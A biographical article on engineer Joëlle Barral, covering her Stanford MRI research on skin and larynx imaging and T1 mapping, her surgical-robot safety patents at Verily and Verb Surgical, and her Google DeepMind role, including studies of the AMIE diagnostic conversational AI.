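# Joëlle Barral's career from medical imaging to Google DeepMind

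## Education and research on magnetic resonance imaging, 2001–2014

Joëlle Barral is a French engineer and a senior director of research and engineering at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. She works in Paris and leads a team across Europe and North America, according to the Prairie Institute, a French centre for AI research. Google formed the laboratory in 2023 by merging DeepMind, a London company it had bought in 2014, with its own Google Brain team. Before moving to AI research, Barral spent eight years at Verily, a life-sciences company that grew out of the research division Google[x] and took its present name in 2015. Alphabet, Google's holding company, then owned Verily too. Before Verily, she worked in magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), the subject of her doctorate at Stanford University and of her first job after it.

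### École polytechnique and Stanford

Barral entered École polytechnique, an engineering school near Paris, in 2001, according to *Patrons*, the school's page on its supporters. Students at that time took the *cycle ingénieur*, which they entered after two or three years of preparatory classes, and France ranks its diploma with a master's. The Prairie Institute and the World Health Summit, a health conference, both list her degree from the school as a B.S. in mathematics and physics, but this is a loose translation, since the school did not open a bachelor's course until 2017. Her M.S. in electrical engineering is a separate degree, from Stanford.

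The fullest list of dates for the following years is on Stackforce, a profile site whose entry on Barral appears to copy her own online CV. According to that entry, she analysed silicon photomultipliers, a kind of light detector, at the Max Planck Institute for Physics in 2004, then built software for an array of optical sensors, and spent the summer of 2005 at General Electric working on the artefacts that metal causes in CT scans. The entry lists her at Stanford's Magnetic Resonance Systems Research Laboratory from September 2005 to July 2010. Only the end of this period has firm independent support, since Stanford's library dates her thesis to 2010.

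Professors Dwight Nishimura, John Pauly and Albert Macovski lead the laboratory, according to Stanford Electrical Engineering's *Dwight Nishimura & John Pauly* (2020). Nishimura and Pauly were Barral's main advisers, and Nishimura is the last author on most of her imaging papers. Edward Damrose, of Stanford's department of otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat medicine), also advised her, which helps to explain why half of her electrical engineering thesis concerns the larynx.

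### How MRI makes an image, and why small things are hard to see

An MRI scanner uses three magnetic fields to measure signals from hydrogen nuclei in the body's water and fat (Tamir, Blumenthal and colleagues, *MRI acquisition and reconstruction cookbook*, 2025). The first is strong and constant, typically 1.5 or 3 tesla (T) in a hospital. It gives the nuclei a slight net magnetisation along its direction and sets the frequency at which they precess, or turn about the field like a leaning top. At 1.5 T, they precess about 64 million times a second. The second field, a radio pulse at this frequency, tips the magnetisation sideways. As the magnetisation turns, it induces a small voltage, the signal, in a nearby coil. The third field, the gradient, varies with position, so the signal's frequency and phase depend on where the nuclei are. The scanner repeats the pulse many times with different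 gradients to fill a grid of measurements called k-space, which a Fourier transform turns into an image.

The signal in magnetic resonance imaging gets weaker as the resolution gets finer. The signal from a voxel (the three-dimensional counterpart of a pixel) is proportional to the volume of tissue in it, and a cube 0.1 mm on a side holds a thousandth of the tissue in a 1 mm cube. Averaging reduces noise only with the square root of the scan time, so making up a factor of a thousand would take a scan a million times longer. Engineers therefore use stronger magnets, or small coils placed against the body, which pick up less noise from the rest of the body but can image only a few centimetres deep at most.

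Long scans are also vulnerable to movement. Every measurement in k-space contributes to the whole image, so a cough that spoils a few of them can leave ghosts throughout it.

In her thesis, *In vivo high-resolution magnetic resonance imaging*, Barral gave clinical reasons for imaging the skin and larynx at high resolution. People with narrowed arteries in the limbs are prone to skin ulcers, which doctors often find so late that amputation is the only treatment left, and a sharp enough image might reveal earlier changes in the skin. In cancer of the larynx, the stage and the choice of treatment depend on whether the tumour has invaded cartilage. The outermost layer of skin is roughly 100 micrometres thick, and *Application Value of High Resolution Magnetic Resonance Imaging in Preoperative Evaluation* puts the resolution needed to tell the skin's layers apart at 100 micrometres or better.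 The parts of the larynx are larger but rarely stay still. Breathing moves the vocal cords, and a swallow can shift the whole organ by several centimetres, according to *Improvements in High Resolution Laryngeal Magnetic Resonance Imaging*.

### Skin

For skin, Barral used coils about an inch across. *In vivo high-resolution magnetic resonance skin imaging* (2010), which she co-wrote, compares three pulse sequences, the timed series of radio pulses and magnetic field gradients used in a scan. Two were fast but prone to artefacts wherever the precession frequency was slightly off. The third showed the hypodermis, the fatty layer under the skin, more sharply but deposited more radio energy in the body. Increasing the field strength from 1.5 to 3 T almost doubled the signal-to-noise ratio in the dermis, the middle layer, but raised it only slightly in the hypodermis. Barral and her co-authors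 obtained voxels of 117 × 117 × 500 micrometres in under six minutes.

Barral and colleagues used a half-inch coil to scan the calves of healthy volunteers at 7 T, a field strength that few hospitals have. *Ultra-High-Resolution Skin Imaging at 7 T*, a 2010 conference abstract, reports a resolution of 100 micrometres in all three directions from a 30-minute scan. Her co-authors were Khalighi of GE Healthcare, Watkins, Lustig, Hu and Nishimura.

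Fat was one obstacle because its hydrogen precesses slightly more slowly than water's. Scanners use frequency to determine position, so fat appears in the wrong place, and the error grows with field strength. The group recorded the signal at three delays, spaced so that fat fell a further third of a turn behind water each time, and used the three recordings to calculate separate images of fat and water.

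Movement was also a problem. Although the volunteers lay on their backs with the coil under the calf, the leg still moved by up to 1.2 mm, or twelve voxel widths. Clamping it would have squeezed the dermis, so the scanner instead took "navigators", brief extra readings along each axis in turn, from which software calculated how far the leg had shifted. A simple shift changes only the phase of the k-space data, by a calculable amount, so the computer can undo it afterwards. The correction visibly sharpened the outermost layer of the skin. It assumes that the leg moves as a rigid block, but Barral and colleagues noted that skin stretches and that their set-up may have let it do so.

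### Larynx

That assumption fails in the throat. In *Real-Time Motion Correction for High-Resolution Imaging of the Larynx* (2010), Barral, Santos and Nishimura presented navigator data from a patient with laryngeal cancer. The data showed a steady breathing motion that changed the shape of the larynx, along with sudden jumps and a slow drift towards the end. Phase correction cannot repair data corrupted by swallowing, so the scanner has to acquire those data again.

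An older method, the diminishing variance algorithm, built up a histogram of measured shifts and had the scanner repeat the measurements that lay far from the most common position. It handled slow bulk drift poorly. If the patient gradually sank into the table, more and more data looked wrong and the process might never settle. In 2011, Barral, Santos and colleagues presented a version that corrects rigid shifts first and then examines the remaining error, which reflects coughs, swallows and other changes of shape, in *Real-Time 3D Motion Correction for High-Resolution MR Imaging of the Larynx*. The scanner repeats the measurements with the most error first, while the patient is still lying in it. After each pass, the operator sees a new image and decides whether to stop.

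Their test used a 1.5 T scanner, three coils made for the larynx and one volunteer. They told the volunteer to swallow and cough at will, and to move most while the scanner measured the centre of k-space, where movement degrades the image most. The full scan took about five and a half minutes, with 4,096 measurements of 80 milliseconds each. Repeating 14% of the measurements added about 46 seconds and was enough to produce an image free of motion artefacts at a resolution of 0.5 × 1 × 1.5 mm.

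The journal version, *Real-Time Motion Correction for High-Resolution Larynx Imaging* (Barral, Santos and colleagues, 2011), added experiments on phantoms (test objects) and reported a substantial reduction of artefacts in healthy volunteers. Damrose and the radiologist Nancy Fischbein were co-authors. Volunteers who coughed on request were a fair test of the algorithm, but they had no tumours, so it remained unknown whether the method would help surgeons stage cancers better, which was the thesis's original purpose.

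### Measuring T1

Barral's most widely reused work came from a side question about T1, the time constant with which tissue regains its magnetisation along the main field after a radio pulse. T1 is longer in stronger magnets, so the nuclei have recovered less when the next pulse arrives, which offsets part of the gain from the stronger field. To find out how much, she had to measure T1 in skin.

The reference method is inversion recovery. A 180° pulse turns the magnetisation upside down. The scanner waits for an inversion time, TI, then tips whatever magnetisation has grown back with a 90° pulse and records it. Repeating this for several values of TI traces out a curve:

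S(TI) = a + b·exp(−TI/T1)

If the inversion is perfect and the tissue recovers completely between repetitions, a equals the full magnetisation M, b equals −2M, and the signal crosses zero at TI = T1·ln 2. For tissue with a T1 of 900 ms, about that of white matter in the brain, the crossing comes at 624 ms. An early shortcut, the "null method", used the measured crossing time to calculate T1.

Real pulses are seldom perfect. If the pulse turns the magnetisation by only 160°, recovery starts from −0.94M, b becomes −1.94M, and the signal crosses zero at about 596 ms. Anyone who assumes a perfect inversion will divide this time by ln 2 and report a T1 of about 860 ms, 4% too low. Repeating the pulse before the magnetisation has fully recovered can cause a larger error. Full recovery takes about five times T1, and few patients can lie still that long at every TI. If the inversion is perfect but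 repetitions are only 1,550 ms apart, as in later studies, a rises to about 1.18M and the signal crosses zero at 476 ms. Dividing by ln 2 then gives a T1 of 687 ms, nearly a quarter too low.

Both faults change a and b. Neither touches the T1 in the exponent, provided the scanner keeps everything except TI the same from one measurement to the next. So the remedy is to assume nothing about a and b and to fit them along with T1. Barral, Gudmundson and colleagues (2010), in *A robust methodology for in vivo T1 mapping*, did this with the full signal, which has a phase as well as a size. That makes a and b complex numbers, two unknowns each, and five with T1. (The abstract of the thesis counts four.)

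The usual Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm, which starts from a guess and improves it step by step, is slow when every pixel has five unknowns. The paper's contribution is a faster method. For any given value of T1, the equation is linear in a and b, so ordinary least squares gives the best pair directly, and only T1 has to be searched for. Since the plausible values for human tissue lie in a limited range, a computer can try a grid of them and keep the one with the smallest misfit. This requires no starting guess and avoids the risk of settling on a local optimum. Many scanners save only the size of the signal, which turns the negative early part of the curve positive; for such data the new method also determines which points to flip back.

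The new fit matched the accuracy and precision of the old one in simulations and phantoms, and was up to 75 times faster according to *Welcome to the Inversion Recovery blog post Jupyter Notebook!*, a tutorial from the open-source MRI software project qMRLab. The group then measured white and grey matter at 1.5 T, and dermis, hypodermis and muscle at 1.5, 3 and 7 T. Barral concluded in her thesis that the longer T1 slightly reduces the benefit of a stronger magnet for skin imaging but does not cancel it. Her co-authors on the paper were Nikola Stikov, Maryam Etezadi-Amoli, Petre Stoica and Nishimura. They released the code with the paper, and the equation above is an option named "Barral" in qMRLab's *inversion_recovery* module.

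### What other laboratories found

Laboratories still disagreed on T1 values despite the better fit. *On the accuracy of T1 mapping* (Stikov, Boudreau and colleagues, 2015), which Barral co-authored, examined why published values for white matter at 3 T ranged from 690 to 1,100 ms. Faster techniques seem to cause much of the disagreement. *T1 Mapping*, a 2013 conference abstract by Boudreau, Stikov and Pike, simulated small errors in the radio field and in the removal of leftover signal between pulses. With these errors, one fast method gave values that were too low and another gave values that were too high, and scans of ten healthy people showed the same pattern. Inversion recovery stayed close to the true values when used with a proper fitting model, for which the abstract cited the 2010 paper. *Multi-site, multi-platform comparison of MRI T1 measurement using the system phantom*, which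 covered 27 scanners, also found only minor errors with inversion recovery and much larger ones with a fast alternative.

In December 2019, two study groups of the International Society for Magnetic Resonance in Medicine announced the *Reproducibility Challenge 2020* to test whether independent teams could get the same T1 values by following the acquisition settings in Barral's paper. The challenge received eighteen submissions, with scans of a standard phantom or of human brains. Boudreau, Karakuzu and colleagues published the results in *Repeat it without me* in 2024, and concluded that the original paper did not give enough detail to reproduce the measurement. In the genu, a bundle of white matter near the front of the brain, T1 varied by 5.9% between submissions and by 3.2% within them. In the cortex, the figures were 16% and 6.9%.

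The organisers analysed the data centrally, so most of the disagreement presumably arose at the scanners, where teams had to fill in details the paper omitted. This is a common fault in written protocols, not a flaw in the fitting method. Tamir and colleagues point out that manufacturers can program scans with identical nominal settings quite differently. The 5.9% figure is larger than the 4% error in the 160° example, so a laboratory that fits its curves carefully can still lose that much accuracy through a detail of the scan that nobody wrote down.

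### The Biodesign fellowship and HeartVista

Barral consulted for two companies in 2009, while still a student, according to the Stackforce CV. For MicroMRI, she improved a pulse sequence and motion correction for images of the fine structure of bone. The other company, PharmaJet, makes a needle-free injector and wanted to see how fluid spreads in skin. After her doctorate, she held Stanford's Simon Stertzer Biodesign Innovation Fellowship, which the CV dates from August 2010 to June 2011. Fellows look for unmet needs in clinics, build prototypes of devices to meet them and plan how to bring those devices to market. The Prairie Institute confirms the fellowship but not the months. The 2011 larynx abstract lists her under bioengineering instead of electrical engineering, which is consistent with the fellowship.

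The larynx algorithm ran inside RTHawk, a system for controlling a scanner and reconstructing its images in real time, which Juan Santos had described in 2004. By 2011 Santos gave his affiliation as HeartVista, a Stanford spin-off in Los Altos, California. Barral then joined HeartVista and developed a software package for using MRI to examine heart valve disease and ischaemic heart disease, in which the heart muscle gets too little blood. Motion is a greater problem when imaging the heart than the larynx, because the heart never stops moving.

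The Prairie Institute's biography supports Barral's job at HeartVista and the product, but the other details come only from her CV. It lists her as the company's first employee, working there from January 2011 to January 2014, with the first months overlapping the fellowship. It also dates HeartVista's first clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration to June 2014, two months after she joined Google[x].

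## Surgical robots and surgical video at Verily, 2014–2022

Barral joined Google[x] as a hardware engineer in April 2014, stayed when its life-sciences group became Verily, and later moved to software. Her CV on Stackforce lists her as an engineering manager from May 2018 to February 2020, in charge of the software team for Verb Surgical's robot, and then as Verily's software lead until May 2022. The Prairie Institute also calls her head of Verily Surgical but gives no dates.

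### Verb Surgical

Verily and Ethicon, a Johnson & Johnson company that makes surgical instruments, set up Verb Surgical in 2015 to build a new surgical robot. Verb said that both companies supplied technology, expertise and money. Some of the robotics came from SRI, a Californian research institute, which announced that Verb would bring its technology to market. Verb planned to combine a robot and its instruments with better imaging, data analysis and machine learning, hoping to improve results for patients and lower hospitals' costs.

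Verb was still testing its platform in preclinical laboratories when it appointed a new chief executive, according to Surgical Robotics Technology's *Kurt Azarbarzin appointed President and CEO at Verb Surgical*. Johnson & Johnson bought Verb out in the first quarter of 2020, before Verb had a robot on sale. It went on to develop a robot called Ottava, which surgeons first used on patients in a clinical trial in April 2025. In January 2026 the company applied to the US Food and Drug Administration to market Ottava. It is unclear how much of Verb's design, or of the software from Barral's team, survives in the robot.

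Accounts of Barral's part in Verb differ. RAISE Summit's *Joelle Barral*, a conference biography, says she "spearheaded" the venture. The Prairie Institute and the World Health Summit describe her as part of the team that started it, in wording so similar that both probably took it from one text. On her CV, she claims only to have led the software team, starting in May 2018, more than two years after Verb began, and Verb had its own chief executive. The evidence supports calling her a member of the founding team who later ran the robot's software, but not the leader of the whole venture.

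### How a surgeon controls the robot

A surgeon controls this kind of robot from a console, watching live video from an endoscope (a thin camera inside the patient) and moving a controller in each hand. Software turns these hand movements into commands for motors in the robot's arms, which hold the camera and instruments such as graspers, scissors and needle drivers. The surgeon uses pedals and buttons for other commands, such as switching instruments. The instruments can work through small openings, which causes less damage than open surgery.

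Because every command and every frame of video passes through a computer, software can record an operation, and machine learning was meant to let it learn to recognise what is happening. *Systems and methods for prevention of surgical mistakes*, a 2022 patent that Barral shares with three colleagues, describes one trained program that recognises the anatomy visible at each step of an operation and another that recognises how the instruments should be working at that step. The system can then show the surgeon information about the anatomy in view. *Detecting Events During a Surgery*, a patent application by Barral, Donhowe and colleagues (2022), describes a way of using trained models to find events in surgical video.

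Some of her other patents concern finding the useful parts of a long recording, comparing surgeons' techniques and detecting delays. Models for these tasks need many labelled images to learn from, and two of the patents cover a surgical simulator that supplies labelled data.

Two safety patents describe in more detail how this was supposed to work. They record what the inventors claimed, but they report no tests and don't show that a product was in use.

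### Detecting a dropped controller

On many surgical robots, a mechanical linkage supports the hand controls. *Detection of unintentional movement of a user interface device* (2022) concerns controllers that the surgeon holds freely in the air, either wireless or on a flexible cord. These can move and turn in any direction and may cost less, but a surgeon can drop one, and if the robot copied the fall, it could injure the patient. Barral's page on Patent Leaderboard, a site that ranks inventors, lists Kamilla Tekiela and Caitlin Donhowe as her co-inventors.

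The main inputs come from the controller. An accelerometer, a gyroscope and a magnetic tracker measure its movement, while pressure and touch sensors show how the surgeon is holding it. A single point of contact suggests the surgeon has lost control of it, and a sudden change from two points to five suggests a fumble. The inventors also propose a camera pointed at the surgeon and a microphone to detect a controller hitting the floor.

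Simple thresholds catch the obvious cases. The system treats a movement as unintentional if the controller accelerates faster than a hand would move it or moves while nobody is touching it. For less obvious cases, the inventors propose a recurrent neural network, which processes data in sequence and can take earlier movements into account. Engineers would train it on recordings from simulations, laboratory tests and real operations, with each movement labelled as intentional or unintentional. They could create more examples by splicing recordings of dropped controllers into recordings of normal use.

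The network could also learn how a particular surgeon moves and flag departures from that pattern. The inventors suggest it might learn this from the start of an operation, perhaps the first 100 milliseconds. That seems very little to learn from. They also propose using a calibration session beforehand or recordings of the surgeon's earlier cases, which seems more practical.

The inventors consider a missed drop much worse than a false alarm, so they combine the detectors with an "OR gate", which raises an alarm if any one detector does. If three detectors each missed 5% of drops, and their errors were independent, together they would miss only one drop in 8,000. However, if each also raised a false alarm on 1% of normal movements, the combination would do so on almost 3%. Real detectors would reduce misses by less, because those that rely on the same sensor would tend to miss the same drops.

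The inventors acknowledge that constant pauses would make the robot unusable, so its response depends on how likely it is that the surgeon has dropped the controller. If a drop is unlikely but can't be ruled out, the robot limits the speed of its instruments or scales down their movements. If a drop is very likely, the robot stops, or pauses until the surgeon confirms that it should continue. It can freeze all its arms or only the one that the controller was moving. The surgeon could make the system stricter near critical anatomy and more lenient during steps that require abrupt movements.

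The patent's broadest claim covers any system in which a processor uses data from free-moving controllers to identify an unintentional movement, then alerts a surgical robot so that the robot can restrict its own movement. Machine learning appears only in narrower claims.

### Checking the robot's tools on video

The second invention deals with instruments the surgeon cannot see. *Robotic Surgical Safety via Video Processing* (Donhowe, Barral and Jin, 2022) describes a robot that disables any tool outside the camera's field of view, because a surgeon who moves an unseen tool may injure the patient. The inventors filed the application in November 2019, and the US patent office granted the patent in September 2022. A second patent with the same title and inventors followed in April 2025.

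The robot uses a kinematic chain model to estimate each tool's position from the lengths of its arm's segments and the angles of the joints. It does the same for the camera, then works out which tools should be in view. Small errors grow along the arm, so a 1° error in a joint reading shifts the estimated position of a 60 cm arm's tip by about 1 cm. The robot may therefore leave an unseen tool active or lock one that the surgeon can see.

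The inventors add a second estimate, from the video. A convolutional neural network, a type often used to recognise images, finds the tools in each picture and identifies them as graspers, scissors and so on. The software then pairs the tools it has found with the tools it predicted, choosing the set of pairs Ω that gives the smallest total mismatch:

min over Ω of Σ [α₁·D(Pᵢ, Pⱼ) + α₂·D(Tᵢ, Tⱼ)], summed over the pairs (i, j) in Ω

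Here P is a tool's position in the image and T its type, i stands for a tool found on video and j for a predicted one, and D measures how much the two differ. The weights α₁ and α₂ set the relative importance of position and type. If an error in the joint readings puts the predicted grasper closer to the visible scalpel than to the visible grasper, the type term can still produce the correct pairing. The robot's response depends on the result:

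| Result of the comparison | Response |
|---|---|
| A tool predicted to be in view is missing from the video | Disable the tool or slow it down |
| A tool predicted to be out of view appears on the video | Enable the tool |
| A paired tool is of the wrong type | Disable the tool and warn the surgeon |
| Position and type both match | Check how hard the tool is pressing |

The robot can disable a tool by ignoring the surgeon's commands to it, locking its motors or cutting off the energy the tool uses to seal tissue. The surgeon can recover an out-of-view tool by moving the camera to it and then bringing both back to the operating site.

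Tissue can hide a tool from the camera even when the tool is where the surgeon is working. The network might then fail to find it, and the robot, which disables missing tools, would lock it in the middle of a task. The inventors suggest using ultrasound or other imaging to locate hidden tools.

The force check estimates how hard a tool is pressing, which the surgeon cannot feel. The software treats the tool and its arm much like a spring. If a force of 2 newtons bends them by 1 mm, a tool that appears 2 mm from its predicted position is pressing with about 4 newtons. The system warns the surgeon when the force passes a threshold, and it can pause the robot if the force passes a higher one. If every tool appears displaced in the same way, the camera has probably moved, and the software subtracts that shift.

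The force check is the least convincing part of the design. Donhowe and her colleagues turned to video because predictions based on joint readings are often wrong, yet the check assumes that the difference between prediction and video comes from force. They state this assumption, but apart from the correction for the camera, they give no way to tell a bent tool from a misread joint. None of the 17 claims in the 2022 patent covers the force check.

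### The patent record

Patent Leaderboard credits Barral with 51 US patents and ranks her second among 419 inventors at Verily. Verily owns 49 of the patents, and ExploraMed NC7 and Willow Innovations own one each. The number of separate inventions is smaller, because an inventor can obtain several patents from one original application. The 50 most recent patents have 32 distinct titles, and four share a title on comparing videos of surgical techniques. The list also lags behind the work, with 25 of the 51 patents dating from after May 2022, when, according to her CV, she left Verily. None belongs to Verb, so the list doesn't show which inventions, if any, went into its robot.

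Her earlier surgical patents include ones for an optical probe, the controlled cutting of tissue and the detection of blood vessels, which fits her start in hardware. The later ones are mainly for video and software. Most were joint work. Martin Habbecke is a co-inventor on 17 of the 50 most recent patents and Xing Jin on 16.

The exceptions are five patents on digital pathology, the use of computers to capture and analyse images of tissue samples. Two are titled *Pathology data capture* and three *Enhanced pathology diagnosis*. Barral is the sole inventor listed on each, so they are the clearest record of her individual work at Verily, although they are unrelated to the robot.

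Her work on maternal health consists of two patents on synchronising breast pumping with infant feeding, granted in 2018 and 2022. TREA's patent listing, *Joelle Karine Barral*, gives Willow Innovations as the owner of the later one. She shares both with at least seven other inventors. Verily owns neither patent, so this work was probably not part of her job there.

### The Pierre Faurre Prize and alumni work

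In 2019 Barral won the Pierre Faurre Prize. The foundation that supports École polytechnique has awarded it since 2002, according to *Simona Cristea-Floris is the recipient of the 2009 Pierre Faurre Prize*. Large companies that helped found the foundation fund the prize, which commemorates Pierre Faurre, a former chairman of the school's board and member of the French Academy of Sciences. According to École polytechnique's 2025 press release on a later winner, the Michelin engineer Claire Fauvarque Nuytten, the prize goes to a young graduate who has developed an innovative activity or project within a company, and whose early career combines technical mastery, management skills and international success.

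Barral was then managing the software team for Verb's robot in California, a position that fits all of these criteria. The Fondation de l'École polytechnique lists her award among the highlights of 2019 but does not explain why she was chosen.

She also joined the board of the Friends of École Polytechnique, the foundation's sister organisation in the United States, according to the school's page on its supporters. The page describes her as a software engineering manager at Verily.

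## Leading research at Google and Google DeepMind in Paris since 2022

Barral moved back to France in April 2022 to become an engineering director at Google Research. In November 2023 she joined Google DeepMind as a senior director of research and engineering. Both dates come from her CV on Stackforce, which still listed her in that post in spring 2026. A Google press release (2024) confirms that she was at Google DeepMind by February 2024, when she also sat on the French government's Commission on Artificial Intelligence.

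Her job covers foundational research, both theoretical and experimental, on frontier models (the most capable current AI models), along with early-stage research in AI and the life sciences. She also leads Google DeepMind's healthcare work, according to the Prairie Institute. The most recent honour listed in the institute's biography is the 2019 Pierre Faurre Prize.

### The Paris AI hub

Google opened an AI research and development hub in the ninth arrondissement of Paris on 15 February 2024. More than 300 researchers and engineers work there, not all of them Barral's staff. They come from Google DeepMind, Google Research and the teams that develop YouTube and Chrome. Many probably worked for Google in Paris before the hub opened. Vincent Simonet, who runs engineering for Google in France, said in Choose Paris Region's *Paris Has Become a Key Player in the AI Race* that the company had had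 research and development teams in the city since 2011.

Simonet cited the design of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, as an example of their research. Google DeepMind's researchers in Paris used deep learning to produce chip designs much faster, published the results in *Nature* and released the code.

The hub also hosts classes and meetings for students, start-ups and charities. Google promised to fund AI projects at the CNRS, France's national research centre, on subjects such as safety and the environment, with researchers from the hub as mentors. It also aimed to train 100,000 professionals in AI tools by the end of 2025. Simonet said later in 2024 that just over 10,000 had been trained.

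Bruno Le Maire, then finance minister, welcomed the hub as proof that France led Europe in AI, but added that competition for French talent would be fierce. In the same press release, Barral said the hub would encourage dialogue and collaboration between research institutes, universities, companies and people who wanted to learn about AI.

### AMIE and its scientific leads

The best-documented healthcare project on which Barral is credited is AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a research system that asks patients about their symptoms and suggests what might be wrong. It runs on a large language model, an AI system that can answer questions and hold conversations after being trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next.

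Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) described AMIE in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, published in *Nature*. Barral is 21st of the 26 authors. Tao Tu and Mike Schaekermann are listed first, and Alan Karthikesalingam and Vivek Natarajan last, where the scientists who led the work usually appear. She also co-authored the first study of AMIE with real patients, which has 48 authors and five named joint leaders: Natarajan, Schaekermann, Karthikesalingam, and the physicians Marc Cohen and Adam Rodman. Barral's post makes her responsible for Google DeepMind's share of such projects, but AMIE is not her invention.

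### Training on simulated consultations

Tu and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2, a general-purpose Google model, which means they trained it further for a particular task. The training data included medical exam questions, summaries of hospital notes and 89,027 transcripts of real consultations in the United States. The transcripts covered only 168 conditions and reasons for a visit, and real conversation is full of slang, interruptions and things left unsaid.

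To cover more conditions, the researchers had AMIE practise on invented patients. It first wrote a case description, using web pages about who gets a condition, its symptoms and its treatment. Copies of AMIE then played the patient, the doctor and a moderator who decided when the conversation was over. A fourth copy, the critic, had the correct diagnosis and told the doctor what to improve. The doctor then began again with the same patient, using the earlier attempt and the criticism. Each case went through this revision twice.

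One round of this produced 11,686 conversations, four for each of 613 common conditions and two for each of 4,617 rarer ones. The researchers threw out conversations in which AMIE had missed the diagnosis and added the others to its training data. The newly trained model then produced the next round.

This kind of self-play is best known from games such as Go, where the rules determine the winner. A consultation has no such score, so the researchers used the correct diagnosis instead and relied on the critic to judge empathy, professionalism and coherence. They acknowledged that AMIE could improve only as far as they could describe a good conversation to the critic. Using one model for every part also carries a risk, since the critic may overlook the same things as the doctor.

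During a real conversation, AMIE takes three steps before each reply. It first summarises the information it has about the patient, lists possible diagnoses and notes what is missing. It then drafts a reply, usually with further questions, and finally checks the draft for factual errors, repetition and lack of empathy.

### The test against physicians

Tu and colleagues tested AMIE with a version of the objective structured clinical examination, in which trainee doctors see actors who play patients from a script. Of the 159 scenarios, 75 came from India, 70 from Canada and 14 from the United Kingdom. Twenty actors played the patients. Each scenario was performed twice by text chat, once with AMIE and once with one of 20 primary care physicians, in random order. Each chat lasted up to 20 minutes, and the actors did not know whether they were chatting with AMIE or a physician.

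Afterwards AMIE and the physician each submitted a differential diagnosis (a ranked list of conditions that might explain the symptoms) and a plan for tests and treatment. Three specialists from a pool of 33 then rated each pair of consultations without knowing which was AMIE's.

AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate. It also scored significantly higher on 30 of the specialists' 32 criteria and 25 of the actors' 26. The specialists found no significant difference in whether the advice to see a doctor in person or by video was appropriate, or in whether the consultation contained invented facts. The exception among the actors' criteria was acknowledging mistakes, which applied to few conversations.

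The physicians listed about five possible conditions on average, while AMIE listed ten. A longer list is more likely to contain the right answer, but this can't explain the whole result, because AMIE also did better when only the first diagnosis counted.

The researchers also gave AMIE the transcripts of the physicians' consultations and asked it for a diagnosis. It did about as well as it had with its own transcripts, and better than the physicians themselves. AMIE's advantage therefore seems to have come from interpreting information better, rather than from getting more of it out of patients. An automated rater scored this experiment, although its scores broadly agreed with the specialists' in the main test.

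The comparison put the physicians at a disadvantage. Doctors seldom take a history by live text chat, and these physicians had only two practice sessions. They could not examine the patient or hear the patient's tone of voice. AMIE also wrote much longer replies, which the actors may have taken as a sign of care, so its high marks for empathy are hard to interpret.

The scenarios also differed from ordinary primary care. Much of a family doctor's work is ruling out disease, but only ten scenarios were designed mainly around patients with no worrying new diagnosis. The researchers left out children's medicine and psychiatry, and did not properly test whether AMIE treats some groups of patients worse than others. In separate simulations, its diagnoses were less accurate when the patient had poor English.

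### AMIE with real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results of a study in which 100 adults used AMIE before urgent appointments at a large primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. Google ran the study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, and Alphabet funded it.

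This AMIE was a different system from the one in *Nature*. It ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer general-purpose Google model, without medical fine-tuning. The team still used simulated patients, but to refine the model's instructions rather than to train the model. After 50 conversations the system had become slow, so the team switched to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the results combine both models.

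Patients typed their answers on a computer up to five days before the appointment. AMIE took a history, summarised it for the patient to correct, and offered possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The clinic then sent the doctor a transcript and a summary. A physician watched every conversation by screen-sharing, with instructions to stop it if there was a risk of harm, or if the patient became seriously distressed by the AI or asked to end the session.

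The supervisors never had to stop any of the 100 conversations, which is encouraging but still compatible with a true rate of stops of up to about 3%. They stepped in to comment in three cases: once to rule out a possible emergency, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. The clinic had screened out patients who needed emergency care, were pregnant or had come about their mental health. So the study could not show whether AMIE recognises a real emergency, which is probably the most important safety question for a system that talks to patients first.

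Two patients missed their appointments, which left 98 for the analysis. Eight weeks later, three physicians read each patient's records and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE had listed it, or something very close, in 88 cases (90%). It was among the first three suggestions in 75% of cases and was the first in 56%.

These figures may slightly overstate AMIE's accuracy. In 52 of the 98 cases, the final diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgement because no test had confirmed it. The clinic had sent AMIE's suggestions to the treating doctors in advance, which could have influenced the diagnosis later counted as correct if the doctor had read them. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher in these 52 cases, but it was still high in the 46 confirmed by a test.

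Brodeur and colleagues also asked physicians to rate AMIE's diagnoses and plans against those of the treating doctors, without telling them which were which. The ratings showed no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses, or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans. The doctors' plans were more practical and more cost-effective. AMIE no longer had the large lead it held in the simulated test, but the doctors could now examine patients, consult their records and read AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had only the chat.

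The blinding was weaker than the researchers suggested. They reported that the raters correctly guessed the source in only 59% of cases. But the raters made a guess in 84% of cases, so about 70% of their guesses were right, well above chance.

Doctors who had read AMIE's output rated it helpful in 75% of 44 completed surveys, and in interviews compared its notes to those of a third-year medical student. In another 16 surveys, the doctor had not had time to read the material. Patients had a better opinion of AI after the conversation than before it, but fewer than half thought AMIE would keep their information confidential or found it honest and trustworthy. They also rated the conversation lower than the actors had in earlier studies, which suggests that actors are an imperfect guide to what patients will think.

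### Later versions and a larger trial

Google has tested AMIE in several other roles. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff et al., 2025) tested AMIE and 20 clinicians on 302 difficult published cases. The correct diagnosis was among the first ten suggestions in 59.1% of cases for AMIE alone, 51.7% for clinicians using AMIE, 44.4% for clinicians using search engines and standard references, and 33.6% for clinicians without help. Clinicians using AMIE did worse than AMIE alone, so they apparently overlooked or rejected some of its correct suggestions.

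A later version of AMIE handles treatment over several visits. One component talks to the patient, and another checks the plan against hundreds of pages of clinical guidelines. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, also in *Nature*, compares it with 21 primary care physicians on 100 scenarios played by actors. According to Google, AMIE matched the physicians overall, and its plans were more precise and closer to the guidelines.

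In August 2026, Palepu (2026) announced a version that holds live video consultations. It can detect a cough, observe how a patient walks, and guide the patient through a physical examination. This addresses one of the main limits of the Boston study, but Google has so far tested it only in simulated consultations.

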